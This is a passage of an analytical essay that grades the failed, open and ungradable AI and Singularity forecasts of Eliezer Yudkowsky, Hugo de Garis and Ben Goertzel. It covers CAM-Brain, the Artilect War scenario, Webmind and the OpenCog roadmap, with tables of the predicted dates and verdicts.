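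Yudkowsky didn't do this calculation in the post, and the match with his two target dates may be a coincidence. With a doubling time of two years, the same cut would have moved the date to 2005 or 1998. With either doubling time, one unpublished change to his estimate of the brain's computing power was enough to remove hardware as a reason for delay. Twenty years later, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) attacked the use of such estimates to predict when AI will arrive.

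The third reason was that nanotechnology, and to a lesser extent cognitive science and commercial AI, had advanced faster than he expected. The fourth was that he had stopped asking how absurd it was to imagine himself drawing a pension and started asking by when he had to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. A cautious person answers the second question with the earliest plausible date, so the year he quoted would become earlier even if he had learnt nothing new about AI.

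Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked "Where is the beef?" and wanted to see the plans, the staff and the funding. Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had said he "thought" he knew how to do it, although he had written that he had figured it out. He had no finished design, no money and no engineers, and the institute was still waiting for tax-exempt status. When Atkins asked for evidence about the brain, he told her that she was welcome to write the argument up for a journal herself. He said his job was to pick the best argument he could find and make his best guess from it, "whether peer-reviewed or not".

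The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in July 2000, published a fuller version of the guess on its website. It predicted that a smarter-than-human AI would arrive between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, and called this a guess that depended heavily on funding. People often repeat the years and leave out the funding condition. The omission matters because the institute never specified how much money it meant, so no one can settle whether the condition was met. But Yudkowsky gave Fehlinger the upper limit of 2020 without any condition, and that forecast has failed.

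| When he wrote it | Date | What he was dating | Kind of date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | Five or ten years from the start | Superhuman AI built by his own project | Conditional forecast | Ungradable |
| September 1999 | 2020 | AI built by other people | Expectation | Failed |
| October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | Singularity | Wish | Ungradable as a forecast |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Singularity | Target date | Ungradable as a forecast, though he missed the target |
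| January 2000 | 2002–2020, with 95% probability | Nanotechnology | Probability range | Failed |
| January 2001 | 2020 at the latest | Singularity | Expectation | Failed |
| Probably by May 2001 | 2021 | Human-equivalent computers, with the Singularity four years later | Projection of a trend | Failed for the Singularity |
| About 2001, for the institute | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Superhuman AI built by the institute | Conditional forecast | Ungradable |

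Three of the rows were more than just targets, and a fourth seems to have been as well, but it is unfair to Yudkowsky to count every row as a failed prediction.

### "A different person"

Yudkowsky later told readers to assume that anything from 2001 or earlier was written by "a different person" with his name, and called 2002 and 2003 doubtful. His website describes everything dated 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". Both notices cover every date in the table, but they withdraw all his early work at once, so readers can't tell from them which forecasts he thought were wrong or what mistake had produced those forecasts.

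He explained himself at greater length in 2008, in a series of autobiographical posts for Overcoming Bias, a blog to which he and Hanson were the main contributors. They are mostly about morality and danger, and the dates are a side issue. As a young man, he wrote, he had reasoned like this:

1. Either there is such a thing as real moral value or there isn't.
2. If there is, a superintelligence will probably discover it and act on it.
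3. If there isn't, a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than the present one.
4. In both cases the right course is to build a superintelligence as soon as possible.

The third step does not follow from the second. Something can matter a great deal to people without being a fact that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and then care about. A machine might understand human morality perfectly and not care about it. Yudkowsky came to believe that this would happen by default, and that his own project might have killed everyone if it had worked.

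Yudkowsky gave up his 1997 plan slowly. By his own account, he had still not ruled out in 2002 that it could have worked.

This change of mind undermined the target dates more than new evidence about timing could have. In the *Plan*, 2005 was better than 2010 because an early AI would prevent a war fought with nanotechnology. Once Yudkowsky thought that a carelessly built AI was itself likely to be the catastrophe, he had reason to dread an early date.

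He gave up the dates, the hurry, and the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. He kept I. J. Good's feedback loop. The website where he dismisses his early work also carries his later writing on the intelligence explosion and on AI as a global risk, which he presents as close to his current views. He also remained very confident, but where in 2001 he thought he could build a superintelligence soon, by 2022 he thought whoever built one would be unable to control it.

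### Whether the early record counts against him

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, usually called "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote as though humanity had almost no chance of surviving AI. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, responded that June on the Effective Altruism Forum with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought the post was wrong, would do harm if many people adopted its view, and was getting more attention than it deserved because Yudkowsky had written it. Some readers justified their deference by Yudkowsky's track record, so Garfinkel examined it.

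Two of his examples, the forecasts of imminent disaster from nanotechnology and the institute's guess of 2005 to 2020, came from the early years. One of the more recent examples was Yudkowsky's position in a 2008 debate with Hanson that a single project might leap far ahead of the rest of the world without enormous computing power.

Readers objected that Yudkowsky had been about twenty when he made the early forecasts, that he had repudiated them long ago, and that anyone's record looks bad if a critic picks out only the failures. Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's youth in the post, and he did not claim to give a balanced list.

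The point about age is fair. Most people would rather not answer for what they thought at twenty, and Yudkowsky has criticised his younger self more harshly than Garfinkel did. But anyone who discounts the dates because of his age must also discount the credit admirers give him for taking superhuman AI seriously in the 1990s, long before most computer scientists did, because that credit is based on the same documents.

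The failed forecasts are poor evidence about the danger of AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky underestimated how hard it would be to build a superintelligence, but he could have been badly wrong about that and still be right that controlling one is harder. If anything, his early mistake was too much optimism about what a small team could do.

The failed dates are better evidence about how Yudkowsky tends to become certain. In 2001 he moved a date by many years, largely because of a design he hadn't written down and an argument about neurons that nobody had reviewed, and he called the date he had just abandoned ridiculous. If he still reaches near-certainty through arguments that few other people find convincing, that episode is a reason to discount his certainty. His defenders would say that he changed his methods as well as his conclusions. The failed dates can't settle this, because they all come from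 before the change. The later examples on Garfinkel's list are more useful to a reader deciding how far to defer to him.

### Dates since then

Yudkowsky has mostly stopped predicting specific years. In October 2017 he published an essay arguing that people shouldn't expect any clear signal that general AI is near, because even those closest to a breakthrough often can't see it coming. One of his examples was Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, though the two of them flew in 1903.

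He did accept a deadline in a bet that January with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan paid him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030. Caplan had to pay first because Yudkowsky could not collect if he were right.

Because the $100 is also a loan, Yudkowsky could have taken the bet at even money without thinking doom by 2030 was likely, though people sometimes cite it as his forecast. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone who would otherwise borrow at that rate loses nothing by taking the bet, even if he sees no chance that the world will end. Someone whose savings earn 2% above inflation would have turned $100 into about $129 by 2030, so he breaks even if he sees a 35% chance of extinction and a 65% chance of having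 to pay the $200. Yudkowsky also said, half-jokingly, that he took the bet because Caplan was famous for winning his bets and he wanted that record on humanity's side.

The bet isn't about the Singularity, either. Caplan would win if somebody built a friendly superhuman AI in 2028, or a hostile one that didn't kill everyone until 2031.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The title is a conditional forecast with no year. In the book, they argue that the outcome is much easier to predict than its timing.

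## De Garis: deadlines for artificial brains and a war over machines after 2050

In early 2001, Yudkowsky expected the Singularity in about 2008, while de Garis (2001) wrote that machines of near-human intelligence would take decades. De Garis made this forecast in a draft of *The Artilect War*, which he published as a book in 2005. Yet since 1993 he had been announcing that his own work would produce an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001.

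De Garis set deadlines a few years ahead for his own machines, and all of those deadlines have passed. His main prediction was a war in the second half of the 21st century over machines far more intelligent than people, and he expected to die before anyone could test it.

### How to grow a brain

A neural network is a set of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass signals to one another. For his doctorate in Brussels, de Garis used a genetic algorithm, a form of trial and error that imitates natural selection, to find networks of at most 16 units that could make a stick figure walk. He then evolved separate networks, which he called modules, to make a simulated four-legged creature turn, peck at food and mate. He thought enough modules wired together would make an artificial brain. But each added module slowed his computer, so he wanted special hardware.

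The CAM-Brain project, which he began in 1993 at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, was meant to provide it. The name comes from "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes its state at every tick of a clock, following a fixed rule about its own state and those of its neighbours. In the version that went into hardware, the team evolved a module like this:

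1. Each cell in a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells receives a growth instruction, such as "go straight" or "turn left".
2. Some cells become neurons and send out growth signals. The signals follow the instructions in the cells they reach and lay down branching trails, which are the module's wiring.
3. Test signals run along the wiring, and the machine scores how closely the output matches what the engineer wanted.
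4. The machine copies the instructions of the best modules with small random changes, discards the worst and repeats the cycle for a few hundred generations.
5. An engineer stores the finished module in memory and evolves the next one. Other engineers decide how to connect the modules into a brain.

Evolving modules was attractive because nobody needed to understand the wiring. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) report evolving a module that responded to a moving line, much as some cells in a cat's brain do, and say they had no idea how it worked. They evolved it in a software simulation because the hardware wasn't ready.

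### A billion neurons by 2001

In 1993 most researchers were working with tens or hundreds of artificial neurons, and de Garis says people laughed when he announced a goal of a billion. He defended the number in a December 1995 progress report, *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*. By his calculation, ten of the best machines then available would have needed nearly five months to evolve a million neurons. He assumed that electronics would double in both speed and density every two years, so eight years would bring four doublings of each, or 16 × 16 = 256 times the performance. Ten machines built in 2001 could then evolve a million neurons in 13.6 hours and a billion in 19 months. A hundred machines could evolve the billion in two months.

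Eight years is the correct span for a project that began in 1993, but only six were left by the time of the report. Performance would grow by a factor of 8 × 8 = 64 in six years, so the hundred machines would need nearly eight months. De Garis also noted that his figures left out the time people would spend thinking.

De Garis's 2001 date for a billion-neuron brain was a forecast as well as a target, and it failed. In his papers, he usually calls the billion neurons an aim, but according to the abstract of a 1997 seminar, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he expected to build the brain by 2001 and to finish on time.

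The schedule had started to slip by then. A post from late 1997, *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, has the brain growing tenfold about every two years, to a million modules, enough for roughly a billion neurons, in 2001–2002, and to ten million modules with 2,000 engineers in 2003–2005. A year later de Garis and colleagues described a machine for at most 32,000 modules and 40 million neurons, though they called a billion neurons "still reachable if we really want".

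The machine was late. The manufacturer stopped making the chips it needed, and Michael Korkin, the Colorado engineer building the machine, had to test the remaining stock himself. He delivered the first machine to ATR in early 1999, but it didn't work well enough for real experiments until mid-2000. By 2001, de Garis put its capacity at 64,000 modules and 75 million neurons, which he called "only one order of magnitude off".

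However, 75 million was the number of neurons the machine could hold, and nobody had filled that capacity with working modules. A module's cube has 13,824 cells, and the design allowed one neuron in each block of 12, so a module had room for 1,152 neurons and 64,000 modules had room for about 74 million. An article such as de Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, can easily give the wrong impression, because its subtitle describes using the technique to "Build a 75 Million Neuron Artificial Brain" for a robot kitten. In the same year, de Garis admitted that he still had no artificial brain to show anyone. His team was evolving modules one at a time, and some failed to evolve at all.

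The hardware came within a factor of about 13 of the target, but the brain had hardly been started. The machine could evolve a module in a few seconds, so 64,000 modules would have taken it a few days. De Garis and his co-authors estimated that each module would need half an hour of human thought, or 32,000 hours for all 64,000, which is about 16 years of full-time work for one person. They thought a million modules would take 120 engineers two years, but in December 1995 the project had six people at ATR. The human work, which De Garis had left out of his extrapolation, held him up.

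### From Kyoto to Xiamen

De Garis left ATR at the end of 1999 and took the project to Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels, where the regional government gave him about a million dollars to build a brain for a small robot. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001, and he moved to Utah State University. *MULTI-MOD* (de Garis and Batty, 2004), from his time there, presented software for running a brain of 10,000 evolved modules on an ordinary PC, less than a sixth of the number the old machine could hold. He is not known to have finished a brain in Utah either.

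After 2006 he worked in China. De Garis's conference paper *The Artilect War* (2008), which shares its title with the book, mentions a four-year "China-Brain Project" with 3 million yuan and a goal of 15,000 modules. Six months into the work, de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, in *The China-Brain Project*, gave the budget as 10.5 million yuan and the goal as 10,000 to 50,000 modules, which would control a walking robot by the end of 2011. (Ben Goertzel was one of the co-authors.)

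By October 2008, the team at Xiamen University had evolved detectors for faces, shoes and mobile phones. A shoe detector correctly rejected faces about 95% of the time. The face tests used five photographs each of six people. The team had given up on evolving the robot's movements because the robot came with software that controlled its 25 motors. They had not yet connected any modules, and planned to start with a "micro-brain" of about a dozen.

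De Garis retired in late 2010, a year before the project was due to end, and there is no known published account of a finished brain. The paper says only that the team hoped to reach its goal, so 2011 was a target date and can't be graded as a forecast.

### The industry twenty years away

De Garis also kept predicting an industry that would grow out of this work, mostly in household robots.

| When he wrote it | What he expected | When | Verdict |
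|---|---|---|---|
| December 1995 | Brain building ranks with oil, cars and construction | About 2015 | Failed |
| Late 1997 | Brain-like computers are a trillion-dollar industry | About 2017 | Failed |
| December 1998 | Possibly a trillion euros a year, if artificial brains work well enough | About 2018 | Ungradable |
| Early 2001 | About a trillion dollars a year | About 2021 | Failed |
| October 2008 | The world's biggest industry | About 2030 | Open |

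The forecast date moved by fifteen years over a period of thirteen years. The first four forecasts all give "twenty years", the habit Charles Platt had complained about to Vinge.

In the 2001 version, the most detailed, de Garis thought it "highly likely" that within twenty years artificial brains would be cleaning people's homes, minding their children, talking with them and giving them unlimited information. He was roughly right about the last two, because chatbots that could do both became popular within two years of his date. But the chatbots ran in data centres, and nobody had evolved them module by module. Robots that can be trusted with a child did not arrive, and the forecast as a whole failed.

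### A trillion trillion times the brain

De Garis thought household robots would eventually lead to "artilects", his name for godlike machines with artificial intellects. De Garis argues in the conference paper that they could outdo the brain by a factor of a trillion trillion or more:

1. If chip components go on shrinking at their usual rate, one atom will be able to store one bit by about 2020. An object that fits in the hand has about 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, so it could store 10<sup>24</sup> bits.
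2. An atom can switch state in 10<sup>-15</sup> seconds. The whole object could therefore make about 10<sup>40</sup> switches a second. (Strictly it is 10<sup>39</sup>, but he rounds up.)
3. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with about 10<sup>4</sup> connections that carry at most 10 bits a second. That makes 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second.
4. Dividing 10<sup>40</sup> by 10<sup>16</sup> gives 10<sup>24</sup>, a trillion trillion. For a machine the size of an asteroid he gets 10<sup>36</sup>.

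Heat is the obvious difficulty. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in the 1960s that erasing a bit of information always releases a little heat, and ordinary computers erase bits constantly. At room temperature, a machine that erased 10<sup>40</sup> bits a second would give off more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knew that such a circuit would explode, so he relied on reversible computing, in which every operation can run backwards and the machine never has to erase anything.

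Reversible computing is sound in theory, but it would have to work almost perfectly. A handheld artilect with a hundred-watt power supply could erase a bit on only about one switch in 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Reversible circuits also have to run slowly to produce almost no heat, and de Garis wanted his to switch in a quadrillionth of a second.

De Garis's 2008 forecast of a handheld device storing a trillion trillion bits by 2020 has failed. Physicists have stored a bit on a single atom in the laboratory, but no handheld device has anything close to that capacity. His 2001 version, which was conditional on Moore's law lasting until 2020, is harder to grade because he allowed the doubling to take "every year or two". Over 19 years, doubling every year gives growth of about 500,000 times, while doubling every two years gives about 700 times.

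Some of his colleagues objected that computing capacity isn't intelligence. De Garis replied that nature had assembled intelligent, conscious people out of molecules, so it could be done, and science would learn to copy the process. That is a good reason to think such a machine is possible, but it doesn't show when one will be built. He seems to have accepted this, writing in 2008 that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second and still far from intelligent.

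De Garis's timeline allows time for the software to prove difficult. He expected the hardware in the 2020s, but in 2001 he wrote that nobody would build a true artilect in the 30 to 40 years he had left to live, which puts the first one after 2031 at the earliest. Vinge also expected the software to be difficult but had left much less time for it. If someone built an artilect in 2029, de Garis's forecast would turn out to have been too cautious.

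### Cosmists, Terrans and the war

De Garis predicted that artilects would split humanity. Cosmists would want to build them, as a kind of scientific religion, despite the risk that the machines might wipe people out. Terrans would want to stop them from being built because of that risk. A third group, the Cyborgs, would want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. De Garis said he was a Cosmist at heart but was raising the alarm in public so that people could choose.

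He expected events to unfold roughly like this:

1. Molecular-scale tools reveal how the brain works, and engineers copy what they learn into household robots. In 2001 he imagined millions of people owning robots that talk "quite well" in about a decade.
2. New models get cleverer every year, and owners start to wonder where it will end.
3. Political parties form around the question of whether to build artilects.
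4. The argument turns violent. People assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories.
5. The Terrans decide to strike while they can still win. They seize the global government that de Garis thought likely to exist by the middle of the century, and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs.
6. The Cosmists have prepared for this and fight back, and billions of people die.

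The first stage is late. Millions of people owned robot vacuum cleaners by 2011, but not robots that could hold a conversation. De Garis also wrote in 2001 that the debate would spread from academics to politicians, the clergy and the military "within only a few years", but in 2008 he conceded that it was still largely confined to technical people.

De Garis got the number of deaths by extending a graph of the largest wars, from 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and between 50 and 100 million in the Second. At that rate of growth, a war in 2090 would kill between 4 billion and 17 billion people. The upper figure is about twice the number now alive. Three wars are very few points for a curve, and the graph has no points for the eight decades since 1945, in which no war has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

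De Garis hardly moved the date of the war. In 1995 he expected the question of artilects to dominate world politics "late next century", and in both 2001 and 2008 he put the war in the second half of the 21st century. The predicted war has therefore come nearer each year, while the predicted robot industry has not. But he never explained why the war should happen in 2080 rather than 2050 or 2120. He put the stages leading to it in order but gave few durations, so his argument would fit any of these dates equally well. The forecast remains open until the end of 2100.

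### Whether people could simply merge with the machines

Some critics thought the war was avoidable because people could become artilects themselves. If everyone did, no unaltered humans would be left to feel threatened.

De Garis called this naive because it would work only if everybody changed at the same speed, which he thought they obviously wouldn't. He calculated that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain, so a person with that much added would be "an artilect in human disguise". He imagined a mother who gives her baby such an implant. Almost none of the child's thoughts would be human any more, and Terrans would say she had killed her baby. They would also be more frightened, because they couldn't tell by looking who was still human.

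De Garis is right that people would change at different speeds, but this shows only that some would be left behind and resent it. They would also have to be organised, desperate and strong enough to start a world war, and the faster the Cyborgs improved, the less chance the Terrans would have of winning.

De Garis's political forecast also has a problem. He thought a ban on artilects would fail because neither China nor the United States could risk falling behind the other in intelligent weapons. Yet in his scenario the Terrans take over a global government. That rivalry would not exist under a global government, so it could ban artilects and use police to enforce the ban.

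### What would count as a match today

People now argue in public about whether anyone should build superhuman AI, as de Garis said they would in his lifetime. Yudkowsky, whose views around 2000 were close to Cosmism, now argues against building it.

How far the resemblance goes depends on how "Cosmist" is defined. If the term covers anyone who favours building machines far more intelligent than people, there are many Cosmists, and several run large companies. But de Garis also described Cosmists as people who would put the creation of artilects above the survival of humanity. Most people who build AI say they are doing it for humanity's benefit, and their dispute with critics is over how big the danger is, whereas de Garis's two sides agree about the danger and dispute whether artilects are worth it.

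Events would match de Garis's forecast only if large parties or movements opposed each other mainly over whether to permit such machines. No major party has yet formed around that question, and disputes about jobs, copyright or which country is ahead would not count. An attack on an AI company by one angry person would not be enough either, because de Garis was describing organised violence between established camps.

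De Garis had some evidence for an even split. He used to ask his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. He expected about 10% to say yes, but usually 40% to 60% did. These audiences, however, had chosen to attend a talk on artilects and had just listened to a Cosmist. Asking a representative sample of the public the same question would be a better test.

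## Goertzel: ten years to the Singularity, and the dates that followed

De Garis expected to die before anyone built an artilect. Ben Goertzel, his co-author on the China-Brain paper, has said since at least 2001 that people could have a thinking machine within ten years, usually on condition that someone funded the work. Any verdict on his early dates therefore depends on whether the work received that funding.

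### Webmind's schedule

Goertzel and a few friends founded a company called Webmind in 1997 to build and sell the world's first truly intelligent computer program. They also wrote software that read the news and predicted financial markets, to bring in money in the meantime. The main project soon fell behind. Goertzel (2001) recalled in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that real machine intelligence "was taking longer than I'd initially projected", because his design was theoretical and he had no experience with large software projects.

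Webmind had 50 scientists and engineers at its peak. It ran out of money in the spring of 2001, when investors were abandoning technology companies, but some of the team kept working. Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, described what they could do if someone funded them:

1. Within 18 to 24 months, they complete a first version that knows what it is, holds intelligent conversations and learns from experience. It is "significantly stupider than humans overall".
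2. A couple of years later, there may be a version that competes with people overall. By then the program should also be able to rewrite its own code, which "may well set the Singularity in motion big-time".
3. Within a few more years, there is probably a version dramatically smarter than people.

Counting from April 2001, the human-level version would have arrived between late 2004 and the spring of 2005. Nobody built it, but the forecast can't be graded because Goertzel didn't specify how much funding it required, so nobody can say whether he later received enough.

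In the same article, he used a rough estimate by Peter Voss, another AI theorist, to explain why nobody had built a thinking machine yet. Voss thought that 80% of AI researchers didn't want to work on general intelligence, that journals and funding bodies pushed 80% of the rest into other work, and that 80% of those who remained started from the wrong ideas. That leaves 0.8% of researchers, and Voss thought nearly all of them lacked the resources they needed. If he was right, the slow progress of AI up to 2001 was little evidence of how hard general intelligence was to build, because hardly anybody had tried.

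### Ten years, if people really tried

Goertzel turned this thought into a forecast in a 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", meaning one that turns out well for people. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, he said he now had just seven years left. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live, noted the caveat that "it was ten years if we really tried."

Seven years from 2009 is 2016, which is ten years from 2006 but doesn't fit the condition that people try. If the ten years start when people begin to try, and nobody had begun by 2009, all ten years remained. 2016 was a fixed deadline if the count started in 2006 whether or not anyone was trying. Goertzel may have been joking. In an essay he wrote in 2010, he again predicted ten years, which moved the date to 2020. He republished the essay in 2014, when a reader who missed the original date would have taken it to mean 2024.

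His memory of the event has also changed. When Shapira brought up these talks in the 2026 podcast debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel remembered the title as "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try." That would be a smaller claim, although Goertzel has always expected AGI to lead quickly to a Singularity.

Goertzel compared the effort he wanted to the Manhattan Project. Someone in 1939 who judged by the pace of university physics might have thought the atomic bomb was decades away. The United States government then decided to build one, and exploded it about three years after the project started in 1942. The date depended on that decision, so no one could have predicted it from trends in 1930s physics.

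The comparison works only if effort is all that is missing. By 1942, physicists understood nuclear fission well enough to know roughly what they had to build. Medical researchers did not understand cancer that well when the government declared war on it in 1971, and there is still no general cure, although the government has since spent far more on cancer than it did on the bomb. Goertzel thinks AGI is like the bomb. *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (Robitzski, 2018) quotes him as saying that "we already have the core algorithms that we need" and reports his view that we only have to connect them differently. If he is wrong about that, funding could have produced a great deal of research by 2016 without producing AGI.

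### Whether such a forecast can fail

A forecast of this kind seems impossible to disprove, because if AGI doesn't arrive within ten years, Goertzel can say that people didn't try hard enough.

In the 2026 debate, Shapira suggested that Goertzel had been about a decade early and then, after hearing the full title, that people hadn't tried hard enough. Shapira accepted Goertzel's answer that "the species certainly didn't," but that it was trying now, with trillion-dollar companies pursuing AGI and governments making policy about it.

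This is a good reply because effort can be measured separately from results. We can count the money and researchers devoted to AGI without knowing whether they succeeded, and a count for 2006 would not have shown a Manhattan Project. If someone had started one, the forecast could have failed. The forecast becomes untestable only if its defenders raise the required effort each time AGI fails to appear, so they have to fix the amount in advance.

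Goertzel sometimes said how much funding he needed, and the amounts were small. He once wrote that $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether his design could reach human level, and that with care and luck, as little as $1.5 million a year might produce amazing results within three years. By the first estimate, "really trying" meant spending about $100 million in total.

Shapira also asked how Kurzweil could have predicted human-level AI for 2029, as he did in a 2005 book, without knowing how hard people would try. Goertzel said that Kurzweil's curves already reflected that effort, since people put serious money into a technology only after it has proved itself. That is plausible, but it makes the ten-year forecast less interesting. If investors always wait for proof, they were unlikely to fund AGI in 2006, and Goertzel had little reason to expect the conditions that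 his 2016 date assumed.

### OpenCog

Goertzel's own attempt was OpenCog, an open-source project that his company Novamente started in 2008 with Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Its first code came from a system Novamente had been developing since 2001.

OpenCog keeps all its knowledge in one shared store, the Atomspace, which is a web of nodes and links. Each item has a probability, a measure of confidence in that probability, and scores that determine how much processing time and memory it gets. Several learning programs use the store at once. One reasons from uncertain facts, another evolves small programs for carrying out actions, and others handle perception, attention and goals.

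None of these programs could handle a large problem alone, because the number of possibilities grows too fast. Suppose a robot is learning to fetch a cup, a task that takes ten steps with 20 possible movements at each. There are 20<sup>10</sup>, or about ten trillion, sequences to search. If the reasoning program can rule out all but three movements at each step, only 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000, remain. Goertzel called this kind of help "cognitive synergy", and his design depended on it. No one knew whether real learning programs would help each other that much, and the team could find out only by building most of them and connecting them.

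In 2011 the team published a schedule "all the way from here to advanced human-level AGI", as OpenCog put it:

| Years | What the team planned |
|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | A video-game character with "toddler-level" intelligence and simple conversation |
| 2013–2014 | A complete, integrated early version of an AGI mind |
| 2015–2016 | Humanoid robots working outside the laboratory, and first experiments in proving theorems |
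| 2017–2018 | An artificial scientist that runs a small biology laboratory by itself, and a household robot that takes instructions in English |
| 2019–2021 | "Full-On Human Level AGI" |
| 2021–2023 | Advanced self-improvement |

The team had little money. *OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, a 2011 draft funding proposal by Goertzel and Yu, mentioned six programmers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. It requested $3 million over four years to employ about 15 people and build a system with the general intelligence of a three- or four-year-old child by 2015. Goertzel and Yu hoped the system would be a "Sputnik of AGI" that led governments and companies to invest heavily in the field, and they conjectured that a system beyond human level might follow around 2023.

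They estimated that the existing code covered about 40% of the design. That code had taken ten years, counting Novamente's work, so progress had averaged 4% of the design a year. To finish the other 60% in four years, the team would have to complete 15% a year, nearly four times the earlier rate. Webmind, with more than three times the proposed staff, hadn't produced an artificial toddler either.

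OpenCog is not known to have received the $3 million, so the 2015 date can't be graded. Lack of money is a weaker excuse for missing the long schedule, which mentioned that extra funding might speed up the work but did not make it a condition. OpenCog's *Roadmap* gives more detail on the first two years. The developers expected to reach most milestones in that period with the money they had, and only some goals in computer vision and language depended on a fundraising drive.

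Before 2011, the project's software had controlled virtual dogs in an online world and generated biological hypotheses from medical abstracts. Some of the smaller items on the schedule are too loosely worded to check, but the major ones were not completed on time. The integrated mind was due by the end of 2014. In July of that year, *From here to AGI* (Goertzel and Yu, 2014) described complex architectures aimed at AGI, a class that includes OpenCog, as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". There is no known published account of an OpenCog scientist running a laboratory by 2018. In 2020, when human-level AGI was due to be under way, Goertzel's team was building a new version of the whole architecture, OpenCog Hyperon.

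The forecast of human-level AGI by 2021 failed. The schedule was explicitly conditional on the ideas behind the design being at least roughly correct, but a forecaster can't excuse a failed forecast by saying that his own theory may have been wrong. Either the design was badly mistaken or the schedule was far too short, and Goertzel was responsible for both.

### The money came, for something else

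Large-scale funding for AI arrived in the 2020s. Fortune (2025) reported that companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into computing hardware and the energy to run it, thousands of times the $100 million that Goertzel had once called ample. Most of it went to large language models such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting text and are not based on OpenCog. Goertzel thinks these models could supply an AGI with knowledge but should not be at its centre.

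In 2011 Goertzel and Yu correctly predicted that one compelling demonstration would bring a rush of investment. By Goertzel's account, ChatGPT was that demonstration, though it came from OpenAI rather than his own project.

Whether the ten-year forecast can be graded depends on whom Goertzel meant by "we." If he meant everyone working on AI, people began really trying after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the forecast can be graded in November 2032. If he meant only people working on designs he thinks sound, nobody has met the condition yet, and the forecast can't be graded however much the industry spends. Voss's estimate has the same problem because it excludes researchers with the wrong ideas, so a grader would have to know which ideas are right.

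Goertzel has answered this both ways. In 2020 he thought OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were spending their money on "intellectual dead ends", according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020). By 2026 he was citing the big companies as proof that humanity was trying. It is fair to hold him to the later answer because he gave it in defence of this forecast. If AGI arrives by 2032 through language models, he will have been right that effort was lacking but wrong about which design deserved it.

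The spending also makes it hard to believe the original claim that a serious effort starting in 2006 would have finished by 2016. By 2026, nearly four years of enormous effort, with far better computers than anyone had in 2006, had not produced AGI, even in Goertzel's opinion. Goertzel could reply that the effort went into the wrong design, but he would then be returning to his answer of 2020.

### The remaining wait

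The table gives the time between each statement and the date in it.

| Year of statement | Predicted date | Event | Condition | Wait in years | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Late 2004 to spring 2005 | AGI | Funding | About 4 | Ungradable |
| 2006 | 2016 | Positive Singularity | People really try | 10 | Ungradable |
| 2009 | 2016 | Positive Singularity | People really try | 7 | Ungradable |
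| 2010 | 2020 | Singularity | People really try | 10 | Ungradable |
| 2011 | 2019–2021 | AGI | The design is roughly right | 8–10 | Failed |
| 2018 | Before August 2028 | AGI | None | Under 10 | Open |
| 2020 | 2025–2040 | AGI | None | 5–20 | Open |
| 2020 | 2025–2027 | AGI | "Reasonable funding" for his project | 5–7 | Open |
| 2024 | 2029 or 2030, possibly 2027 | Human-level or superhuman AI | None | 5–6 | Open |
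| 2026 | 2028–2029 | AGI | None | 2–3 | Open |
| 2026 | 2029, possibly 2027 or 2032 | AGI | None | 3 | Open |

The 2020 dates come from a podcast reported by Mind Matters. The 2024 dates come from a summit in Panama, which Al-Sibai covered in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. The last two come from an interview reported in Mint's *AI-proof your future with these 3 skills* and from the debate with Shapira. In a January 2012 dialogue, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser (2012) listed "AGI is likely this century" as a point on which he and Goertzel seemed to agree. The table omits it because a range of up to 88 years is too wide to show a trend.

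Between 2001 and 2018, Goertzel's predicted date moved 23 years later, from about 2005 to 2028. The wait he predicted grew from about four years to about ten and mostly stayed near ten. Charles Platt's complaint about forecasts whose dates move later as time passes applies well to this period.

Goertzel's main estimate has moved by only a year or two since 2018, so the wait has shrunk from just under ten years to about three. He also stopped making most of his dates conditional, so they can now be proved wrong when they pass. He gave the earliest of these dates as a joke at the 2018 conference, saying that human-level AI would arrive on 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and that he would delay it until then "just to have a great birthday party". In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, he called AGI during 2026 "possible, not probable".

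His current estimate of 2029 also implies that his 2018 forecast of "less than ten years", which expires in August 2028, will narrowly fail.

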